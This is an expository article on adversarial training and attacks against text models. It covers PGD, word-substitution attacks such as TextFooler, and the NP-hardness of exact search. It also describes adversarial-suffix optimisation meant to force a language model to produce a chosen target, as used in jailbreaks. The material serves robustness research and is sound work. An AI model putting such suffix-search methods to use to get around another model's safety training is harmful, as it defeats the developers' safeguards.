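# Adversarial search over discrete tokens: why it is hard and how it is approximated

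## The search problem inside adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person would still read or see it as before. The idea is older than deep learning. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to 2004 and to emails that spammers crafted to get past early filters. In the 2010s, researchers found that image classifiers also fail when pixels are changed too slightly for anyone to notice.

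Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches during training for altered inputs that the current model handles badly, then trains the model on them. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, place most of the work on defending text models in this family. The method is only as good as its search for these inputs. For images, the search can rely mostly on gradients. Text consists of discrete tokens with nothing in between, which makes the search a research problem of its own.

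### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is large when the model's answer is bad. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from the set $S$ of allowed changes. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data.

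The formula's inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change that makes the loss largest, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between the two by attacking a small batch of examples, updating the parameters on the results, and moving to the next batch.

The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the largest loss over all allowed changes is small, then no allowed change fools the model. But this holds only for the true maximum. A search that stops at a less harmful input gives only a lower bound on the largest loss, and that bound can be small even when some allowed change fools the model.

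It isn't obvious that one can train on the worst input as though it were an ordinary example, because the worst input changes with the parameters. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient of the loss at the inner maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem's conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks contain kinks and the search finds only approximate maximisers. The evidence that the method still works comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial inputs fell consistently during training.

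### How the search works for images

An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The usual choice of $S$ lets every number move by at most some radius $\varepsilon$, so the allowed images fill a small box around the original (mathematicians call it a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches the box by repeating one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

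The gradient $\nabla_x L$ records, for every number in the image, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves each number by a step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls anything that has left the box back to its nearest edge. (Despite the name, the method climbs here; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

With $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel value of 120 can range from 112 to 128. If the gradient stays positive, steps of $\alpha = 2$ move the value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would give 130, and the projection returns it to 128. Mądry and colleagues used these settings, with seven steps per image from a random starting point in the box, to train a classifier on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after a twenty-step PGD attack.

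PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, and nobody can check every point in the box. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the image. The searches ended at many different places, but at nearly the same loss. They concede that an isolated, much worse input could exist where gradients never reach, but the result suggests that one run finds about as high a loss as many runs would. A weaker search can be useless for training. When they replaced PGD with a single gradient step and allowed large changes, the network learned to handle that step's narrow range of outputs and showed no robustness against PGD.

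### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies commonly hold from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2 and 201,088 for gpt-oss.

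Each token has an index, its place in the model's vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* uses the string "Thanks for all the", whose tokens might have the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The indices are only labels, so adjacent indices don't imply similar meanings. The model therefore keeps a matrix $E$ with one row per token and looks up the row for each index. This row is the token's embedding, which all later computation uses instead of the index.

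The lookup is also a matrix multiplication. Write the token as a one-hot vector, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the vocabulary has just four words and the embeddings have two numbers each:

| Index | Word | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | (1.0, 0.2) |
| 2 | movie | (0.9, 0.4) |
| 3 | plot | (0.1, 1.0) |
| 4 | dull | (−0.8, 0.3) |

The one-hot vector for "movie" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by $E$ adds 0 times the first row, 1 times the second, and 0 times the other two, which gives the second row, (0.9, 0.4).

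After the embedding lookup, a neural network does only ordinary arithmetic, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding. Suppose the gradient for "movie" in a review is (−0.5, 0.2). Adding 0.1 times this gradient to the embedding gives (0.85, 0.42), where the loss is probably a little higher. But no word in the embedding table has that vector. The nearest word is still "movie", at a distance of about 0.05, and the next is "film", at about 0.27, so replacing the new vector with the nearest word undoes the step.

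There is no gradient with respect to the choice of token, because a derivative measures the effect of an arbitrarily small change, and a choice from a list can't change by a small amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) write in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that the set of one-hot vectors "does not admit infinitesimal perturbation". Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so even the smallest edit is a jump, and no token is a near neighbour of another.

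One can still feed the network a vector such as (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) and differentiate there, because multiplication by $E$ works for any numbers. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods which use a gradient at the one-hot vector implicitly extend the problem to such inputs. The gradient at this vector describes how the network responds to a mixture of nine tenths "movie" and one tenth "plot", which no text can contain. It may still be a useful hint about real swaps, but nothing guarantees this.

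### Two forms of the problem

Research on text has mostly worked with two versions of the inner maximisation.

In word substitution, the model is a classifier, for instance one that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker may exchange words for similar ones. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each position $i$ of a text $x$ a substitution set $S(x,i)$, which contains the original word and its permitted replacements. The search is then

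$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \quad \text{with } \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i.$$

Jia and colleagues build each word's substitution set from its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. A distance limit removes remote neighbours, and a language model check removes words that don't make sense in the sentence. The attacker might change "best" to "better" and "films" to "movies", and can change every position at once. Lei and colleagues limit the attacker to changing at most $m$ positions. Their attacker also raises the probability of one chosen wrong label, whereas Jia and colleagues' attacker raises the loss on the correct label.

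The other version concerns models that write text. Such a model computes, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token that might come next. The attacker leaves the prompt $x$ alone and appends an adversarial suffix $s$, a run of $n$ tokens chosen freely from the vocabulary $V$, to make the model produce a target sequence $t_1, \dots, t_T$:

$$\max_{s \in V^{n}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid x, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

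The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole target. If a target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, the whole target has probability 0.01 and the attack objective is −4.6. A suffix that raised the last probability to 0.4 would raise the objective to −3.2, and a target with probability 1 would score 0. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and most later papers minimise the negative of this sum. This is an equivalent problem, but lower values in their plots are better for the attacker.

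The target doesn't have to be harmful or meaningful. *Claudini* (2026) tests search methods on ten target tokens drawn at random, with fifteen free suffix tokens and no other prompt. A method can't exploit the meaning of a random target, so success reflects the quality of the optimisation. The task is also known to have a solution, since fifteen tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the ten.

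In adversarial training, the suffix search supplies the prompt on which the model then learns to behave. Fu and Wang (2026) describe this as two steps in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. The inner step finds the prompt that makes an unwanted response most likely. The outer step lowers the probability of that response to that prompt and raises the probability of a safe one, while a separate term keeps ordinary answers intact. This is not strictly the formula of Mądry and colleagues, because the inner step maximises only the probability of the unwanted response, while the outer loss also depends on the probability of the safe one. Even a perfect search may therefore not return the prompt with the highest outer loss.

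### Counting the texts

The number of candidates is the product of the number of options at each position. If each of twenty positions can hold the original word or one of eight neighbours, there are $9^{20}$ possible texts, about $10^{19}$. A machine that ran the classifier a million times a second would take about 385,000 years to try them all for one training example. If each of the twenty positions can hold any token from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible texts, about $10^{94}$.

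| Search | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| 20 positions, nine options each, at most three changed | 596,001 |
| 20 positions, nine options each, all may change | about $10^{19}$ |
| 20 free tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | about $10^{90}$ |
| 20 free tokens, vocabulary of 50,000 | about $10^{94}$ |
| 20 free tokens, vocabulary of 201,088 | about $10^{106}$ |

Limiting the number of changed words shrinks the search a great deal in short texts but less in long ones. With eight substitutes per word and up to 20 changes allowed, a 200-word text still has about $10^{45}$ variants. For the film reviews of IMDB, a standard dataset, Jia and colleagues count a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. The median would be far higher if every word had eight substitutes. The average review has 239 words by Miyato and colleagues' count, and nine options for each word (the original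 and eight substitutes) would make $10^{228}$ texts. The filters on distance and plausibility evidently leave many words with few replacements or none.

Large numbers alone don't make a search hard, though. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by any whole number from −8 to 8, there are about $10^{3780}$ allowed images, far more than the number of candidates in the suffix problem. PGD still works because the gradient gives a direction for all 3,072 values at once and small steps in that direction lead to other allowed images. Text would also be easy to search if each word contributed separately to the loss. The option that raises the loss most could then be chosen independently at each position, with at most 180 runs of the classifier for twenty positions. In a real network, the effect of one swap depends on the others, and Lei and colleagues prove that finding the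 best combination is NP-hard in general.

### Cheap enough to repeat

Adversarial training must repeat the search for every training example on each pass through the data, because an input that fooled the model earlier may not fool it after its parameters change. This is practical when each search takes seven PGD steps, but Geisler and colleagues estimate that discrete attacks on language models typically take more than 100,000 model calls each. At that rate, a single pass over 25,000 examples would take 2.5 billion calls. *SecPO* (October 2026), a paper on defending models against instructions hidden in their input, still describes gradient-guided token search as compute-intensive to run inside the training loop.

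Adversarial training therefore uses the worst input it can find with a small, fixed amount of computing, rather than the exact maximum. This leaves open whether the trained model can withstand an attacker who searches longer. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) faced this trade-off in *HotFlip* with a news classifier that reads characters. To keep training fast, they computed one gradient per example and changed a fifth of the characters at once. At test time their attacker used beam search, which makes the changes one by one and keeps the several most promising versions of the text at each step. Adversarial training cut that attacker's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attribute the high remaining rate mainly to the test-time attacker being strictly stronger than the one used in training.

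## Why edits that keep the meaning do not form a ball

Searching for the worst allowed input requires first defining which inputs are allowed. For images, the usual choice is a small box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original, which has four convenient properties. A person would give every image in the box the original label. The box is convex, so a search can move in a straight line between any two of its images without leaving the box. Projection onto the box has a simple formula. The same radius works for the whole dataset.

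Adversarial training needs a set of inputs that can all keep the original label. The box is such a set for images, although it leaves out many harmless changes. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than $\varepsilon$, even though nobody would relabel the photograph. Text has no comparably simple set of edits that can all keep the original label.

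### The four properties on text

Adding one word to "The film is good" gives "The film is not good", and changing one letter turns "It is now available" into "It is not available". Yet "I was bored from start to finish" and "At no point did the film hold my attention" mean nearly the same thing and have no words in common. A limit on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements) that is loose enough to allow this paraphrase also allows many edits that reverse the meaning. Tightening the limit just enough to exclude the paraphrase would still allow the insertion of "not".

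An edit that keeps a passage's meaning can still change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to separate modern from Early Modern English.

Convexity doesn't literally apply to text, because two texts have no average. A looser version would require that small allowed edits connect any two allowed texts. "The story is true" and "The story is not false" mean the same thing, but the most direct way to turn one into the other, changing one word at a time, passes through "The story is false" or "The story is not true", which both mean the opposite. Small edits can also change the meaning a lot in total even when each one roughly preserves it. In the sequence "superb", "good", "decent", "passable", each word is a near-synonym of the next,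 but "passable" is much weaker praise than "superb".

There is also no formula for the nearest text with the original meaning. Even checking whether a text has that meaning requires a reader, or a model used in place of one, and finding the nearest such text is another discrete search.

A single radius fails because the edits that keep the meaning differ from sentence to sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend". It lists "urge" only for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. A substitution set that is the same for every sentence has to include both words or neither.

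### Why antonyms are neighbours

Many attacks choose substitutes whose word vectors are close to that of the original word. Ordinary word vectors, such as GloVe, come from statistics about which words occur together, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. This includes antonyms, since a restaurant can be described as expensive or inexpensive without changing the rest of the sentence. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

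Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and moves them according to lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance $d$ between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Writing $v$ for the old vectors and $v'$ for the new ones, and using the settings from their experiments, the method minimises

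$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(v'_u, v'_w) \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max\big(0,\, d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

Suppose "cheap" and "expensive" start with a cosine of 0.7, and so a distance of 0.3. Because they are antonyms, they add 0.7 to the first sum, and this penalty falls to zero only when their vectors are at right angles. If "pricey" and "expensive" start at the same distance, they add 0.3 to the second sum, which falls to zero as their vectors line up. The third sum penalises moving apart words that started close together, which preserves most of what the original vectors captured.

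Mrkšić and colleagues ran the procedure on 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs in under two minutes on a laptop. On a benchmark of 999 word pairs, it raised GloVe's rank correlation with human similarity rankings from 0.41 to 0.58. An individual annotator averages 0.78. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and can't replace "expensive" in any ordinary sentence. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points to a weakness in the first two sums, which move a pair of words regardless of how the pair then relates to all the others.

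Chiang and Lee checked what such neighbourhoods contain. They took words that an attack had replaced in news stories, collected 30 candidate substitutes for each, and sorted the candidates with WordNet. For comparison, they drew candidates from BERT, a pretrained language model that can propose words for a position in a sentence, with the original word either hidden or visible. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

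| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting removed all the antonyms, but only about one candidate in 25 is a WordNet synonym for any sense of the original word. WordNet is a strict standard, so the last column may include some usable words. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate that column.

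A limit on the distance between counter-fitted word vectors can exclude antonyms, but it is much worse at excluding other bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee scored how well the cosine between these vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. A score below 0.5 means that other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its right-sense synonyms are, so a tighter limit tends to keep "recommends", which is usually ungrammatical in place of "recommend", and discard "commend".

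Substitutes taken from WordNet can still change the meaning if the attacker ignores which sense of the word the text uses. In 4,140 texts altered by PWWS, an attack that works this way, about 20% of the swaps used the right sense and 75% used another.

### Measuring whole texts

Other limits compare the whole altered text with the original. Word Mover's Distance treats each text as a collection of word vectors and computes the least total distance the words of one must travel to become the words of the other. Lei and colleagues used it to filter both word and sentence paraphrases, requiring a similarity of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. The measure ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a distance of zero. It also gives little weight to a change in a single word. In a twenty-word text, each word carries a twentieth of the weight, so replacing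 one word with another 0.6 away gives a distance of only 0.03, even if the replacement is an antonym.

A sentence encoder is a network that turns a text into one vector, and an attack can require a high cosine between the vectors of the original and edited texts. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the cosine fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the cosine stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. They attribute this to training, since most encoders never learn to separate sentences that share nearly all their words.

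Language-model probability can be used to enforce fluency. Lei and colleagues required the natural logarithms of the original and altered texts' probabilities to differ by at most 2, so the altered text could be at most about 7.4 times more or less probable than the original. They dropped the limit for emails, where corrupted words made the language model useless. A fluent edit can still change the meaning. "The film is bad" is as natural as "The film is good", and a model filling the blank in "The film is ___" is likely to propose both words.

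These measures are still informative. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that people were much more likely to accept a swap when the word or sentence vectors were closer. But no cutoff separated the acceptable swaps from the rest, and a maximising search will look for the bad texts that pass whichever cutoff is used.

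### What human judges found

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with their neighbours in counter-fitted vectors and checks the result with a sentence encoder. The paper reported that the attack preserves meaning and grammar, but in one review it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

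Morris and colleagues, who give that example, tested TextFooler and an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and showed each original and altered text to ten crowdworkers, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies got better results partly because they asked whether the texts were "similar", and people readily call two long passages similar when they differ in only a few words.

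They then tightened TextFooler's limits until judges, on average, roughly agreed that the edits kept the meaning. This required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, as well as the grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

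On a set of short film reviews, changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the limits moved it by about 80. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time under the loose limits and 10.6% under the strict ones, compared with 95.0% and 12.0% for the genetic search. A paper that introduces a new search together with looser limits can therefore easily credit the search for a gain that came from the limits.

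Hauser and colleagues asked about single swaps. For each of four attacks on BERT, crowdworkers judged 100 swaps within an eleven-word window, on a seven-point scale. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study of whole texts, with 378 participants, nine attacks and reviews of up to 50 words from three datasets. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative without seeing the original. The two studies share four attacks:

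| Attack | Source of substitutes | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7 for keeping the meaning | Altered texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 55.4% |
| No attack | – | – | 88.8% |

The attacks rank in the same order both times. BAE ranks last even though it required a sentence-encoder cosine similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest threshold of the four.

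Hauser and colleagues estimate from the single swaps that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they assume the swaps are independent. If 24% of swaps are valid, an attack with two swaps is valid 5.8% of the time and one with three swaps 1.4%. They argue that assuming independence, if anything, overstates the share of valid attacks, because readers are less forgiving of several changes at once. It could also understate the share, if valid swaps cluster in the same texts. Requiring every swap to be valid is also a strict standard when the target is a classifier, because a review can contain one silly word and still be clearly positive.

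For training, it matters most whether an edit keeps the label, and the results on this are milder. Across all nine attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave 71.9% of altered texts the correct label, against 88.8% of unaltered ones. For four of the attacks, including TextFooler and the genetic attack by Jia and colleagues, the difference from unaltered texts was not significant. Texts from the other five would often add wrong labels to the training data. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label, which is evidence against using that number as a radius.

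Other ratings were worse. Participants suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they saw both versions, they rated the preservation of meaning 2.11 out of 4 and reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of cases.

Some of this may be due to word substitution itself. People who wrote such attacks by hand for *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) fooled the classifier about half the time, and their texts were only comparable to the machine-generated ones in naturalness and grammar.

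Lei and colleagues' check seems weak compared with these studies. Five people labelled 60 texts, half of them altered, and rated how likely a human was to have written each one. Their majority vote was correct for all the altered Yelp reviews, 80% of the altered emails and 50% of the altered news stories, no better than guessing between real and fake. Lei and colleagues report similar performance on the originals and conclude that the altered texts are faithful to them. But they didn't ask the evaluators whether each text had kept its meaning. The attack also paraphrases whole sentences, so the results for word swaps don't apply to it directly.

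### Limiting a suffix by its fluency

A free adversarial suffix avoids the problem because it has no original wording to preserve. The set of allowed suffixes is easy to define, but almost all of them are gibberish.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on fluency where vision research would use a norm ball. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. An N-gram model estimates the probability of each token from how often it follows the few tokens before it in a large body of text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 10. In a model that looks one token back, swapping the second token changes its own probability and that of the third. If both drop to 0.0001,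 the perplexity rises to about 316, and it is easy to identify the two rare pairs that caused the increase.

The check is a table lookup that doesn't depend on the language model under attack, so researchers can compare attacks on different models under the same limit. It rules out most random token strings, but it doesn't define a neighbourhood of the original prompt, because a fluent suffix can still change the request. It also doesn't give a search a direction to move in.

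### A ball measured by a second model

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) try to recover a ball by measuring closeness with a second model. The target model is the classifier under attack, and the reference model is a sentence encoder. A text is allowed if its reference vector lies within distance $\eta$ of the original's. Because these vectors have length 1, $\eta = 0.2$ is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, the limit that Morris and colleagues chose for a different encoder.

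The texts inside this ball are still isolated points. To get something a gradient can use, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that near the original one can describe rewording by a short list of continuous numbers $u$, each giving the distance moved in one direction. For small $u$, the squared movement of the reference vector is about $u^\top B u$ and that of the target's internal vector about $u^\top A u$, where $A$ and $B$ come from the two models' derivatives. The attacker's problem becomes

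$$\max_u\; u^\top A u \quad \text{with } u^\top B u \le \eta^2$$

and its solution is $\eta^2\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest possible ratio of $u^\top A u$ to $u^\top B u$ (the top generalised eigenvalue of the title).

Suppose there are two independent directions, and a unit step in either moves the target's vector by 1. The same step moves the reference's vector by 1 in the first direction but only 0.2 in the second, so the squared ratios of the target's movement to the reference's are 1 and 25. If the reference's vector can move by at most $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker can take a step of 0.1 in the first direction or 0.5 in the second, and the second moves the target's vector five times as far. The attack exploits rewordings that affect the target classifier much more than the reference encoder. It changes the prediction if it moves the target's vector across the classifier's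 decision boundary.

In these coordinates the allowed set is an ellipsoid. It is convex, its worst point has a formula, and its shape adapts to each text. Whether its members keep the label depends entirely on the reference encoder. If swapping in an antonym barely changes that encoder's output, as Chiang and Lee found with the encoders they tested, the direction with the largest ratio may reverse the text's meaning.

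Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial text. A score computed from the local geometry was good at picking out vulnerable sentences. Given one sentence whose label was flipped by some generated paraphrase and one whose label was flipped by none, the score ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time. The score was poor at predicting how much rewording a flip takes. At the largest radii, the linear theory implied that about 97% of sentences could be flipped, but the actual paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, flipped about 39%. Part of the gap comes from having so few paraphrases, because the number needed to cover the ellipsoid grows exponentially with the number of directions.

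They state that the theory is local and first-order, and that it assumes the coordinates and matrices without saying how to estimate them from real paraphrases. They also state that a failed search proves little about texts outside its list. In a version of the test that perturbs weighted averages of token embeddings, the linear approximation held up to a radius of about 0.03, but none of the generated paraphrases lay within 0.25, so all of them were well outside the range where it held.

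## Exact search is NP-hard

Even if an attacker has a fixed list of allowed words for each position in a text, finding the combination that raises the loss most can be hard. Several proofs show that a method that always found it quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any of those.

### NP-hardness and reductions

Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, $n$. A method runs in polynomial time if its time grows as a fixed power of $n$. If that power is $n^3$, for example, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. Trying every text with two options at each of $n$ positions takes $2^n$ runs, so each extra position doubles the work.

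The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether some allowed version of a film review makes a classifier assign at least 90% probability to the wrong label. Running the classifier once on such a version proves that the answer is "yes". A defender wants to know that no such version exists, but no comparably short proof of a "no" is known.

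A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems, but no one has proved it.

The standard way to show that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new instance answers the old one. The translation has to be fast, and it has to go from the known problem to the new one. Translating text attacks into a known hard problem would not show that finding them is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

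### Subset sum as a sentence

The subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Lei and colleagues reduce it to word substitution by turning each number into a word with one possible substitute. The original word's embedding has the number in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and the substitute's embedding is all zeros. Keeping a word therefore includes its number in the sum, and swapping it leaves the number out.

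The classifier adds up the embeddings and scores the text by how close the sum is to the target. Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 13, with the score $-(\text{sum}-13)^2$. Four words with two options each make 16 texts, including these:

| Numbers kept | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9 | 12 | −1 |
| 14 | 14 | −1 |
| 5, 9 | 14 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | −16 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | −25 |
| none | 0 | −169 |
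| all four | 31 | −324 |

No selection sums to 13, and the nearest sums are 12 and 14, so the highest score is −1. If the target were 12, the highest score would be 0. The answer to a subset-sum problem is "yes" exactly when the highest score is 0, so a method that always found the highest score would solve every subset-sum problem.

Each word contributes separately to the sum, but its effect on the score depends on which other words the attacker keeps. Keeping the 9 raises the score from −169 to −16 if the attacker has swapped out every other word, but lowers it from −1 to −100 if the 14 is the only other word kept.

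The printed proof has a sign error. It maximises the squared distance to the target, which would be easy here because the sum farthest from 13 must be either the smallest possible, 0, or the largest, 31. The reduction needs the smallest distance, so it should maximise the negative of the squared distance. That function is concave (dome-shaped), whereas Lei and colleagues state the result for "some convex" classifiers.

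A different reduction shows that the statement about convex classifiers is still true. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a small network that computes the convex function $\sum |x_i - x_j|$ over chosen pairs of inputs. If every original word is embedded as 0 and its substitute as 1, the score is the number of pairs in which exactly one word has changed. Maximising it is the NP-hard max-cut problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. With three words and all three pairs chosen, the best score is 2, because at least two of the words are always either both changed or both unchanged.

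The max-cut proof also avoids a weakness of the subset-sum proof, which is that subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. For small numbers, a computer can go through the list and keep a table of the totals reached so far, which in the example never has more than 32 entries. The table becomes too large when the numbers have, say, a hundred digits, but no real embedding stores values that precisely. The max-cut network uses only the numbers 0, 1 and −1.

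Neither reduction applies if the attacker can change only a fixed number of words. With at most three changes, the number of candidate texts grows roughly as the cube of the text's length, so trying them all takes polynomial time. The problem becomes hard when the number of changes allowed grows with the text's length.

### Prompts that satisfy a formula

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models that write text. (A "hard" prompt is made of actual tokens rather than freely adjustable vectors.) The inputs to their problem are a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), some queries with their desired answers, and a value $\alpha$. The task is to decide whether some prompt, placed before each query, brings the average loss down to $\alpha$. The loss on one answer is the negative logarithm of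 the probability that the model writes it, so this is the suffix attack's objective with its sign reversed and the free tokens moved to the front. They prove that the problem is NP-complete if the prompt's length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the longest answer.

They reduce from 3-SAT, which concerns logical formulas such as

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c \text{ or } d).$$

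Each bracket is a clause with three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting $a$ and $c$ to true works.

For a formula with $N$ variables and $M$ clauses, Yu and colleagues construct a vocabulary with one token per variable and one per clause. The query is the first clause's token, and the desired answer lists the remaining clause tokens in order. The prompt encodes an assignment by repeating the tokens of the true variables and omitting those of the false ones. The transformer has a single working attention layer, which combines information from different positions to measure each token's share of the text. A variable counts as true if its token's share is at least $1/N$, and as false if the share is at most $1/(N+M+2)$. With six variables and six clauses,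 the cutoffs are 1/6 and 1/14. If three variables are true, each of their tokens fills nearly a third of a long prompt, well above the upper cutoff, and the other three variables' tokens don't appear.

The output layer is designed to favour the next token of the answer only if the current clause is true under this assignment. The loss limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the model must give the whole answer a probability of at least one half. A single false clause brings the probability below that. A prompt that meets the limit therefore reveals a satisfying assignment, and an algorithm that could always decide whether such a prompt exists could solve 3-SAT.

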